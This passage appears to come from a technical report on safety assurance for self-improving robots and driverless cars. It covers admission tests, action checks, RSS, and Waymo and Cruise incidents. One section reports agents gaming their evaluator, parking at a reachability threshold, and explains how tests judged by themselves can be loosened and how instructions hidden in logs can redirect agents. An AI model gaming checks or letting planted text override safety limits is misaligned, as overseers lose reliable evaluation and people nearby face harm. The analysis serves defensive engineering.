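Requiring a clear improvement with every update would also stop the decline. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies such a rule to a driving policy, replacing it with a candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. But the rule doesn't allow for error in that estimate, so if the estimate is too low by chance, a slightly worse candidate can pass.

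### What a clean record shows about rare harm

All these tests compare success rates, and a success rate can stay the same while a rare, serious failure becomes ten times as common. Suppose a policy causes harm in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which such a clean record would still have a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

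If n trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. By the exact formula, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The counting test's 117 pairs come from the same calculation with a stricter confidence level.

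The trials have to be independent. If a robot completes ten trials in each of five rooms, and the room largely decides whether it fails, the 50 trials are worth little more than five, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 45%. In the pushing experiment, 95 updates were adopted without a violation. If those updates were independent, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3%. But they came from only 32 separate runs, and counting each run as one trial raises the bound to nearly 9%.

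Driverless cars show how much evidence it can take to measure rare harm. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, reports more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo estimates the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about 50 crashes for human drivers, or one every 4.4 million miles, and about 3 for the taxis, or one every 73 million miles.

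Suppose the company installs a new policy and wants 95% confidence, from driving alone, that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It needs about 3 × 4.4 = 13 million miles without a serious crash. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo, so this takes about three weeks if every car runs the same version. If engineers update the software in the second week, the count for the new version starts from zero.

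Showing that the new policy is no worse than the old one is much harder. The fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles, which takes roughly a year, without a serious crash. A new policy exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 5% chance of doing so. If the update tripled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would still average about six weeks between them.

Less serious crashes give an earlier warning. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles, a reduction of 82%. That leaves about 185 crashes, or nearly three a week at the fleet's current mileage. If an update tripled that rate, engineers would probably notice within a week or two. But minor crashes may not reveal a rise in serious ones, because a new policy might cause fewer low-speed bumps and still misjudge fast traffic at a junction.

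For some dangers, engineers can avoid the trials. Ma and Wu note that if engineers could prove an update cannot change old behaviour, they would not need the old-task comparisons. SafeAdapt's box of certified weights comes close to such a proof for small networks.

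## Robot programs written by language models, and the check that must not depend on them

When a language model writes a robot program, engineers can test the system that writes such programs and check each command before it reaches the motors. Certifying a box of weights does not apply, because the program has no weights. A month of trials does not suit a program that was written a few seconds ago and that the robot may run only once.

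### Writing the program or writing the reward

Liang and colleagues introduced the more direct method in *Code as Policies* (2022). According to *RoboRSI* (2026), it showed that language models can write programs that combine perception and control functions. For example, engineers might supply one function that finds a named object in a camera image and another that moves the gripper to a position. If someone asks the robot to put the block in the bowl, the model writes a short program that calls these functions in the right order. The program is the policy, and the language model is the policy generator.

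The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) lists Code as Policies among the systems with no feedback, memory or search. Code as Policies did not use the result of one program to improve the next. ProgPrompt (2023) added assertions, which are conditions that must hold before the program continues.

Eureka (2023) used a language model to write the reward rather than the policy itself. Reinforcement learning in simulation then produced the policy, and Eureka revised the reward over successive attempts. DrEureka (2024) aimed to transfer such policies from simulation to real robots.

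An engineer can read a short program before the robot runs it. A reward is just as easy to read, but the behaviour it produces is harder to foresee. Suppose a reward gives one point per metre travelled and subtracts 10 for a fall. A robot that walks 20 metres safely earns 20 points, while one that runs 40 metres and then falls earns 30, so training favours the faster robot even though it falls.

### A robot that repairs its own skills

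Newer systems run a program, analyze what went wrong and rewrite the program. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a library of programmed skills with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

In each round, the network attempts a batch of tasks alone. For every failure, a coding agent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) examines the images and actions and tries three kinds of repair in parallel: rewriting the skill programs, rewriting them with a human demonstration as a guide, and writing a program that calls the network for part of the task. It keeps revising until the robot succeeds or the budget runs out. If several repairs succeed, the system keeps the one with the smoothest motion. It then adds compatible repairs to the library and trains the network on the successful runs.

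An admission test follows. The system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks from the same starting states, and keeps an update if it raises the success rate. Without a margin for chance, such a rule would pass a version that is no better almost half the time. But Liu and colleagues measured their results on separate starting conditions, and the gains are much too large to be luck:

| Simulated benchmark | Network alone | Network and skills together | Cost of the coding agent per round |
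|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, 8 rounds | 11.0% → 84.1% | 30.4% → 90.5% | $431 → $99 |
| RoboTwin, 5 rounds | 46.0% → 77.5% | 48.8% → 87.4% | $719 → $324 |

Part of the gain came from learning from failures. The training matches a failed attempt with a successful repair from the same state and teaches the network to prefer the repair. After one round, the network succeeded in 32.1% of tasks when trained with these pairs and 20.1% when trained without them. Phan's team saw a similar effect in Neural Simplex, where policies did much better if the training penalised their unsafe proposals.

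The evidence from real hardware is weaker. On a two-armed Unitree robot, the network succeeded in 34 of 40 trials after training on 120 demonstrations that the system had collected itself, while a network trained on 200 human demonstrations succeeded in 32. That difference could easily be chance. Adding the programmed skills raised the total to 38. Even on the three tasks where the combined system succeeded ten times out of ten, the true failure rate for each task could be as high as 26%. During training, a person had to put the robot and the objects back in place after each failure.

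Neither success nor smoothness measures how hard a robot pushes or how close it comes to a person. In a simulation with nobody in it, a repair could pass even if it swings the arm through a space where someone might stand.

Similar systems differ in what they change on the physical robot. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes one that tests each revision on a fixed set of practice tasks in simulation, then tests the merged revisions because two repairs that work separately may conflict. The system freezes the software before installing it on a real robot. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent uses results from real robots to rewrite training code for tasks such as inserting a pin into a hole with 4 mm of clearance.

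### 123 rounds without a success

Software can also keep passing its tests while the robot gets no better at its job. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which OpenAI models revised the skills of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The OpenAI models could also install new perception models, but only people could change the tests.

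A revised skill first had to fix the recorded failure that prompted it. It was then compared with the old version in new scenes and on a task reserved for testing. Wang later added tests on recorded failures the agent had not seen and on other skills the change might affect. Dozens of changes passed, but the robot never succeeded at the fridge task.

Faults in the tests explain part of this. One rule required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures of its kind. There were usually only one or two recordings, so fixing one of two was not enough to pass. In other cases, the old version already did so well in the new scenes that the required improvement was zero. About two dozen changes passed because they fixed failures the agent had already studied. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

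Long tasks make testing harder still, because a change to a late step matters only if the robot gets that far. Wang writes the change in the whole task's success rate as

ΔS = (chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of finishing after it),

where Δp is the improvement in the step itself. As a made-up example, suppose each of fifteen steps succeeds 80% of the time. The robot reaches step ten in 0.8⁹, or 13%, of runs, so 100 trials test that step only about 13 times. Improving it from 80% to 90% raises the success rate of the whole task from 3.5% to 4.0%. Harm is just as easy to miss, since a new version that drops jars at step ten would rarely get the chance to do so in a test. Wang suggests starting some trials just before the changed step, but did not try this in the experiment.

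Even a fix that deserved to pass its tests could stop working later. In round 36, a fix for finding the top shelf passed every test and worked well, but the problem returned after the task programs and the robot's viewpoints had changed. The skill for finding shelves eventually grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, far more than an engineer can check at a glance.

Wang's evidence comes from a single run in one simulated kitchen, and the tests and models changed during the run. It shows several ways an admission test can fail, but not which mattered most.

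### Ten proposals against one check

A bad program can pass an admission test, so the robot also needs an action check on each command. Language models put unusual pressure on this check because they can easily try again after a refusal.

Wan and colleagues calculate the effect. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad actions. A language model proposes ten ways to lift a pan of hot oil, all of them bad, and the robot carries out the first one that passes. If the check's errors are independent, it rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A bad action therefore gets through 40% of the time. With k bad proposals and an error rate of α for each, the chance is

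1 − (1 − α)^k.

For fifty proposals it reaches 92%. The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Bad proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The language model can defeat the check by accident. If the check always gives the same answer for the same action, repeating a proposal won't change the result, but each different proposal is another chance for the check to make a mistake.

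Engineers could make the check stricter if they also limited the number of proposals. With at most ten proposals, an error rate of 0.5% per proposal keeps the total at or below 5%. With a thousand, the rate per proposal would have to be 0.005%, and a check that strict might also reject most good actions.

### Certifying the set before the proposal arrives

Wan and colleagues calculate the whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. An action belongs in the set only if it keeps the machine within its safety limits and leaves the fallback controller able to take over. If the generator proposes an action in the set, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

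The robot driving towards a wall brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s. In this example, its sensor measures the wall as 0.7 m away, give or take 0.1 m. The robot can stop within 0.6 m from at most 1.83 m/s, and within 0.8 m from at most 2.16 m/s. The check allows only speeds that are safe at every distance in this range, so the set of allowed speeds runs from 0 to 1.83 m/s. Even if a language model proposed a thousand speeds, the robot would never drive faster than 1.83 m/s. The set is wrong only if the wall is closer than 0.6 m, and more proposals don't make that more likely.

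The robot can carry out a bad proposal only if the set contains that action. If the set contains a bad action, a generator that knew the robot's true state could choose it. With the worst possible generator, the chance of a bad action therefore equals the chance that the set contains one. This holds even if the generator can see the set and the sensor noise, and even if someone replaces it during a run. A poor generator makes the robot less useful, because the fallback takes over more often, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

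The generator must have no route to the motors except through the check. If it can command them directly 1% of the time, any bad actions in that 1% will reach the motors unchecked. On a robot that runs generated code, that code must not be able to call the motor driver directly.

The generator must not be able to enlarge the set either. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that skips certification when the generator reports high confidence, which a bad generator could do every time. Letting the generator's suggestions shrink the set is harmless.

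A check can also lack independence if the language model that wrote the robot's program also wrote the check's rules, because one misunderstanding may then affect both. Zheng and colleagues think models can help draft such rules but should not be trusted to validate them. They want independent checks that the rules are well formed, can all be satisfied, follow from the system's requirements and match its observed behaviour.

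### The risk over a whole run

Wan and colleagues also limit the chance that the machine breaks a safety limit at any point in a run of T decisions. It is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the range the check has estimated. Each ε is the chance that the check miscalculates the set at one decision. η is the chance that the design-stage safety argument, including the one for the fallback, is wrong. In Simplex, where the monitor knows the exact state and the switching rule makes no errors, only η remains.

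In a made-up example, a robot makes ten decisions a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes. If the check relies on random sampling and miscalculates the set once in 10,000 decisions, the middle terms add up to 60%, and the bound is almost useless. If the check uses a fixed calculation that engineers have proved correct, those terms are zero, and with Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the total is 1.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state, and calculating the set without randomness.

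Γ is easy to underestimate. Suppose the robot's state consists of 13 quantities, each with a 95% range. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time. To raise this to 95%, each range has to be about one and a half times as wide. The ranges also have to stay correct throughout the run, which is stricter than being correct 95% of the time at any one moment.

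### When sensors cannot tell two states apart

Wider ranges leave fewer allowed actions, and sometimes the states that the sensors can't rule out require opposite decisions. For example, a robot's camera may have trouble telling an open doorway from one closed by a clean glass door. The robot should drive through the first and stop at the second.

Let α be the chance that the check lets the robot drive when the glass is there, and β the chance that it refuses when the doorway is open. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

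α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0, the check receives the same readings in both cases, so it allows driving equally often in both. A check that lets the robot through 90% of open doorways will also let it drive into 90% of glass doors. If δ is 0.6, a check that allows driving at no more than 1% of glass doors must refuse at least 39% of open doorways.

A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit, and neither can more photographs if the two doorways look identical in all of them. Designers can keep the robot out of buildings with glass doors, allow only actions that are safe in both cases, or hand control to the fallback. Creeping forward until a soft bumper touches something might be safe in both cases. Adding an ultrasonic sensor would also help, because it would raise δ.

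The work is a theory paper marked "Draft v0.5" with no experiments. It assumes that the safe actions in each state are already known. Working them out takes a line of algebra for a robot near a wall, but nobody has a formula for every safe way to handle hot oil in a kitchen. The proof also assumes a single check on the only path to the motors, so a robot with separate checks for its arms and wheels would need further analysis. The calculation about repeated proposals assumes only that the check is fallible, and it is a good reason to distrust any robot that retries until such a check accepts something.

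### Has any robot improved the way it improves?

An action check of this kind would also cover a generator that rewrites itself. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, surveyed how far robots have come in this direction. They distinguish changes to the skills and models a robot uses for its tasks from changes to the procedure that improves them:

| Level | What the system changes without human help | Where it improves |
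|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that lasts | – |
| 1 | Skills or models | The same task |
| 2 | The improvement procedure too | The same task |
| 3 | Skills or models | Across tasks |
| 4 | The improvement procedure too | Across tasks |
| 5 | As at level 4, with independent evidence that each new procedure improves the robot more than the last | Across tasks |

Only level 5 counts as recursive self-improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found no system in the literature that had demonstrated it. The changes must rest on experience from the real world or a physics simulator. To demonstrate level 5, researchers would have to start the old and new procedures from the same robot, with the same experience and budget, and show that the new one produces a better robot.

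A rising success rate is not enough, because later rounds start with more data and better skills. RoboEvo² improved greatly, but its designers had fixed the procedure for finding and testing repairs. Eureka wrote a separate reward for each of 29 tasks, and its developers tested each policy only on the task it was trained for. *ASPIRE* (2026), which stores successful repairs in a skill library, provides stronger evidence of improvement across tasks. Its developers built the library from short tasks and used it on longer, new ones.

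The survey's finding depends on a demanding definition and covers only what researchers have demonstrated, so it is weak evidence about how soon a robot could reach level 5.

### Why the final test must stay out of reach

At the higher levels, a system may revise its own acceptance test. Wang's experiment gives a reason to allow this. People had to repair the tests and the information given to the agents 113 times, about twice for every accepted skill change. When the coding agent declined to change a skill and explained why, its explanation often identified a real fault in the tests. Wang proposes letting agents improve the tests too, with a separate check that replays past decisions under each new test to see which change.

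Zhou and colleagues explain that if a test is used to judge its own revisions, it can become easier to pass while the robot gets no better. Suppose an admission test counts any contact above 20 newtons as a collision, and the system raises the threshold to 60. More policies now pass, and collisions seem rarer. Only a test that still uses the 20-newton threshold would show that the robot is hitting things just as often, or harder.

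They therefore place an independent evaluator outside the system. It consists of tasks and a scoring rule that the system cannot read, train on or change. To judge a revised acceptance test, the evaluator scores the robots that the old and new tests let through. It does not count how many updates each test accepts, because a test that accepts everything would then score highest. The system also must not be able to change the safety requirements or the means of stopping the robot.

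A check that the model cannot change is especially important for language models because they act on text they read. Instructions hidden in a log file can redirect an agent, and Zhou and colleagues insist that such text must never be able to change safety requirements or disable a stop. Storing the tests where the agent has no permission to write protects them better than telling the agent to leave them alone. Wang ran the agents in restricted, read-only containers, but the containers did not hide the run's files or the task reserved for testing until round 74.

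Protecting an evaluator from changes doesn't make it correct. Wang's agents could not edit their evaluator, but they still exploited its errors. The evaluator counted anything within a certain distance of the arm's base as reachable. The robot learned to park at that distance, to within a millimetre in hundreds of cases, and then could not reach far enough to grasp the object. On an easier task, placing an item in a sink, most recorded successes were accidents in which the robot dropped the object elsewhere and it happened to fall into the sink.

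People therefore have to keep repairing the evaluator from outside. Scores from before and after a repair aren't quite comparable, so people have to retest earlier versions of the system or compare versions on a fixed subset of tasks. They also have to limit how much the system learns from the scores, because reusing a fixed test makes the results less reliable even if the system never sees the tasks.

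A new version can hurt someone during a trial on real hardware, even if it fails the test. This risk adds up over rounds, just as the chance of accepting a bad update does. To keep the total risk over 123 rounds below 5%, the risk per round would have to stay below about 0.04%. Running early trials in simulation avoids this risk. On a real robot, an action check can protect people nearby before anyone knows whether the new version is good.

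## Road vehicles: rule-based fallback, and stops that failed

Driverless car companies also train their software in simulation first, and they do not normally let a car learn while it carries passengers. The cars record sensor data, especially where the software performs badly. Engineers retrain the models centrally, test the new version on recorded and simulated traffic, try it on some of the cars, and then send it wirelessly to the rest. Every car runs the same frozen models until the next release, so a fault in one release reaches the whole fleet.

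Safety recalls in the United States have adapted to software that changes. In a software recall, nobody has to bring a car to a garage, and the company may define the defective product by its release dates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers all of Waymo's driverless software released before 7 November 2024.

A later recall suggests that Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a defect that led its robotaxis to pass school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software from that release up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. On 22 September one car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 violations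 documented by the Austin school district, which wanted the cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off times.

The regulator reopened the matter in November 2026 to check whether the software update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

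### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it has to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Who has to get the car there depends on the standard's levels of automation. At Level 2, a driver supervises all the time and is responsible for the outcome. At Level 3, the car may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it must reach the condition without help.

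The standard allows a car to stop in its lane or to move out of traffic first. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but another vehicle may hit the car from behind. Pulling over reduces that danger, but the car has to steer and keep moving despite whatever went wrong, and it has to detect whether its path is clear. The safer option depends on the road and on how much information the car has about its surroundings.

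A stop that is safe for one car can also cause trouble when many cars stop at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions robotaxis shutting down during a power outage in San Francisco. Waymo said at the time that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The outage caused so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

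### A learned driver and a rule-based one in the same Mercedes

Some cars can fall back on another controller before they stop. In January 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that its driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA would have two "stacks", or full sets of driving programs. One is a neural network trained end to end, from camera images to the path the car should follow. The other, a "classical" stack built on NVIDIA's Halos safety system, runs in parallel and is meant to provide redundancy and guardrails.

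In a speech that month, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides whether the learned model can handle the situation with confidence. If it can't, the evaluator gives control to the classical stack, which Huang described as simpler and fully traceable. The evaluator is the monitor in this design, and the classical stack is a fallback controller that keeps the car driving.

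The launch announcements omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the design, including the confidence level at which control switches, how often that has happened on real roads, and how the evaluator measures confidence. They also do not specify a recoverable set for the classical stack, so it is unclear whether the evaluator, like the monitor in Simplex, checks that this stack can still keep the car safe.

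Confidence is a poor substitute for that check. Suppose an evaluator lets the learned model drive whenever the model's confidence that it is right is at least 99.9%, and that this figure is accurate. At ten decisions a second, a model that is always just above the threshold makes a wrong decision every 100 seconds on average. Most of these errors would be harmless, but the evaluator can't identify the harmful ones from the confidence figure alone. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer when a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

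The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road and take over if both stacks fail, much like the safety pilot in the X-62A. The two companies have also announced a version of the S-Class designed for Level 4. That car's last resort must be a minimal risk condition that the software reaches by itself.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A rule-based stack needs rules that an engineer can check. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One of its rules gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

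d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max).

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, as for the robot driving towards a wall. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while braking.

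Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before it starts to brake, by which time it may be doing 31 m/s. It needs another 120.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the safe distance is 79 m, or about 2.6 seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the values chosen:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
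|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 103 m |
| The rear car can only brake at 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| The front car is already standing still | 135 m |

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows the full set of rules. If someone breaks them, a car that follows RSS may still be in a crash, but it will not have caused it.

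The proof assumes that the car has accurate positions and speeds for everything that matters, that its brakes achieve at least b_min on that road at that moment, and that the front car cannot decelerate faster than b_max. If the front car hits a barrier and stops instantly 79 m ahead, a rear car braking at 4 m/s² runs into it at about 21 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the rear car just in time, so a monitor should use all the braking available in an emergency rather than the minimum the formula requires.

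As with the robot near the wall, retraining does not change the formula, but it may change the inputs. If the software that locates other cars is also learned, an update can introduce errors into the distances the formula uses.

### The pull-over in San Francisco on 2 October 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a fallback that worked as designed and made an accident much worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

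A driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing the junction of 5th and Market Streets side by side. A woman was on the crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped.

The software registered a collision, but it placed the woman beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. Exponent attributed this to poor tracking of her position just before the impact. Afterward, her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or track them.

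The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to leave traffic and reach a minimal risk condition at the edge of the road after a side impact. It treated this collision as a side impact, so it moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped when it detected its wheels turning abnormally, which it treated as a fault in the car. She survived with severe injuries.

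California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described the same second manoeuvre and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It also accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the pull-over. Cruise said it had tried to show the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video, but also that staff had failed to mention the dragging. A background paper by the California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

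Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. According to the recall report, the defect was that a car could pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path.

A monitor that checked speed, steering and distance to other vehicles would have allowed the pull-over, because the car moved slowly towards the kerb and its software had no record of the person underneath it. The designers could have required stronger evidence that nobody was trapped before allowing the car to move again. Suppose the software is 99% sure that nobody is trapped, and a stationary car with its hazard lights on has a 0.1% chance of a serious rear-end collision before help arrives. Pulling over would carry a 1% chance of dragging a trapped person, so staying put would be about ten times safer. On a fast freeway, where the chance of a rear-end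 collision is higher, pulling over could be safer.

Waymo has had a milder failure in which its software also lost track of a person. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the company's filings, describes a Waymo that correctly obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the order but did not keep following it while the officer was out of view. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November 2026.

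### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo's other recalls of 2026 concern places where its cars should not have been driving at all:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Kept cars away from likely floods while developing a final remedy |
| June | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Suspended freeway driving, then updated the software |
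| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Suspended freeway driving while developing a remedy |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that no one was injured. Because the sensors had detected the water, the fault was in how the car responded.

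Waymo's account of the freeway recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo attributes the incidents to a failure to recognise the zone, too much priority given to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

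All 13 incidents happened on three days. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver will usually get it right. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes that mistake, the next may too. The 13 incidents are therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence about how often the software fails, and one road layout that it misreads can put several cars among the workers within hours.

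Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the vehicle on detecting that it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but the last three incidents still happened.

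California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November, one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). In such a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on so that nobody can overtake (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. By the end of November, it still had no final remedy.

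Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update made these incidents rarer, but it didn't eliminate them. A fix that handles every recorded layout of cones and signs can still fail on a new one, and a patrol car zigzagging across the lanes is unlike any of those layouts.

### Taking roads away from the whole fleet

Suspending freeway driving is a fallback for a whole fleet rather than a single car. The company narrows the operating domain without retraining or changing the driving policy, because the planner will not route cars onto freeways that are missing from its map. Waymo added its flood restrictions on the day of the San Antonio accident by changing the maps and weather rules. The software remedy for construction zones took longer, and cars that left the freeways on 19 May did not return until late June.

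A restriction works better the less it depends on prediction. Keeping cars off every freeway works even if nobody knows where the next closure will be, whereas keeping them off only the stretches with planned roadworks requires an accurate schedule and does nothing about emergency closures or traffic breaks. Flood restrictions require an accurate forecast of where and when streets will flood. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, although the first restrictions had been in force since 20 April. In November, a partial freeway restriction also failed, within three days, and a complete one replaced it.

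A complete freeway restriction has drawbacks besides lost business. Trips move from freeways to ordinary streets, where speeds are lower but there are more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. A car already on the freeway when the order arrives also has to leave it safely, using the software that the company no longer trusts there.

Regulators can narrow the domain too. A Waymo map shows the area of Northern California, enlarged in November 2025, where the DMV lets the company carry passengers without a driver. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to get its cars out of an area, or keep them out, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Two minutes is quick for a fleet, but a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles in that time.

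### When the monitor does not recognise the hazard

A monitor inside each car would have to detect the closed lane as the car approached. A distance rule such as RSS does not help, because a closed lane is usually emptier than the ones beside it. The car has plenty of room to stop there, so by that measure the closed lane looks the safest. The danger is that a worker or a machine may appear later, perhaps from behind a parked lorry. At 30 m/s, with the values used earlier, the car needs 135 m to stop for a stationary obstacle.

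Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this weakness in a simple highway simulator. They gave a simulated car bad high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or crossing a restricted area, and compared several monitors in 108 runs each:

| Monitor | Faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted area | Missions completed |
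|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31% | 44% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 0% | 31% | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked in the present state | 41% | 29% | 44% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 59% | 15% | 73% |

The Simplex monitor worked properly, but its rules covered only collisions and road margins, and the bad commands didn't violate them. Checking the mission rules without looking ahead detected many faults but didn't increase the number of missions completed, because the warnings often came too late. The rover that tested only its present state also detected danger too late when it was near an obstacle.

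Tsai and Hariri's best monitor was given the locations of restricted areas but still let the car enter one in 15% of runs. A robotaxi approaching new roadworks has to identify the restricted area from cones, signs and flashing lights. If its perception software does not recognise them, the monitor receives no restricted area and cannot apply the rule against entering one. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the tests used only three random seeds and invented faults.

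Engineers can reduce this dependence by making the monitor respond to unfamiliar scenes rather than a list of known hazards. It could check whether the scene resembles those in which the software has driven well, and slow the car down if it doesn't. Slowing down helps even when the car can't identify the problem. Halving the speed from 30 to 15 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 135 m to 40 m. Waymo's June update similarly reduced speed when the car might be in a construction zone, but it still relied on the software to identify that possibility.

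Unfamiliarity is hard to measure, and false alarms can be dangerous. A robotaxi that slows to half speed on a freeway whenever it meets an odd-looking lorry endangers the traffic behind it.

### What the crash rates can and cannot settle

Waymo's overall record is good, and the company now claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Independent evidence is weaker. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. The falling rate shows that Waymo has improved, but doesn't by itself show how its cars compare with human drivers.

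A serious accident can count partly in the software's favour. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), Waymo says the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6. That would have removed almost nine tenths of its kinetic energy. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators have opened inquiries into the crash.

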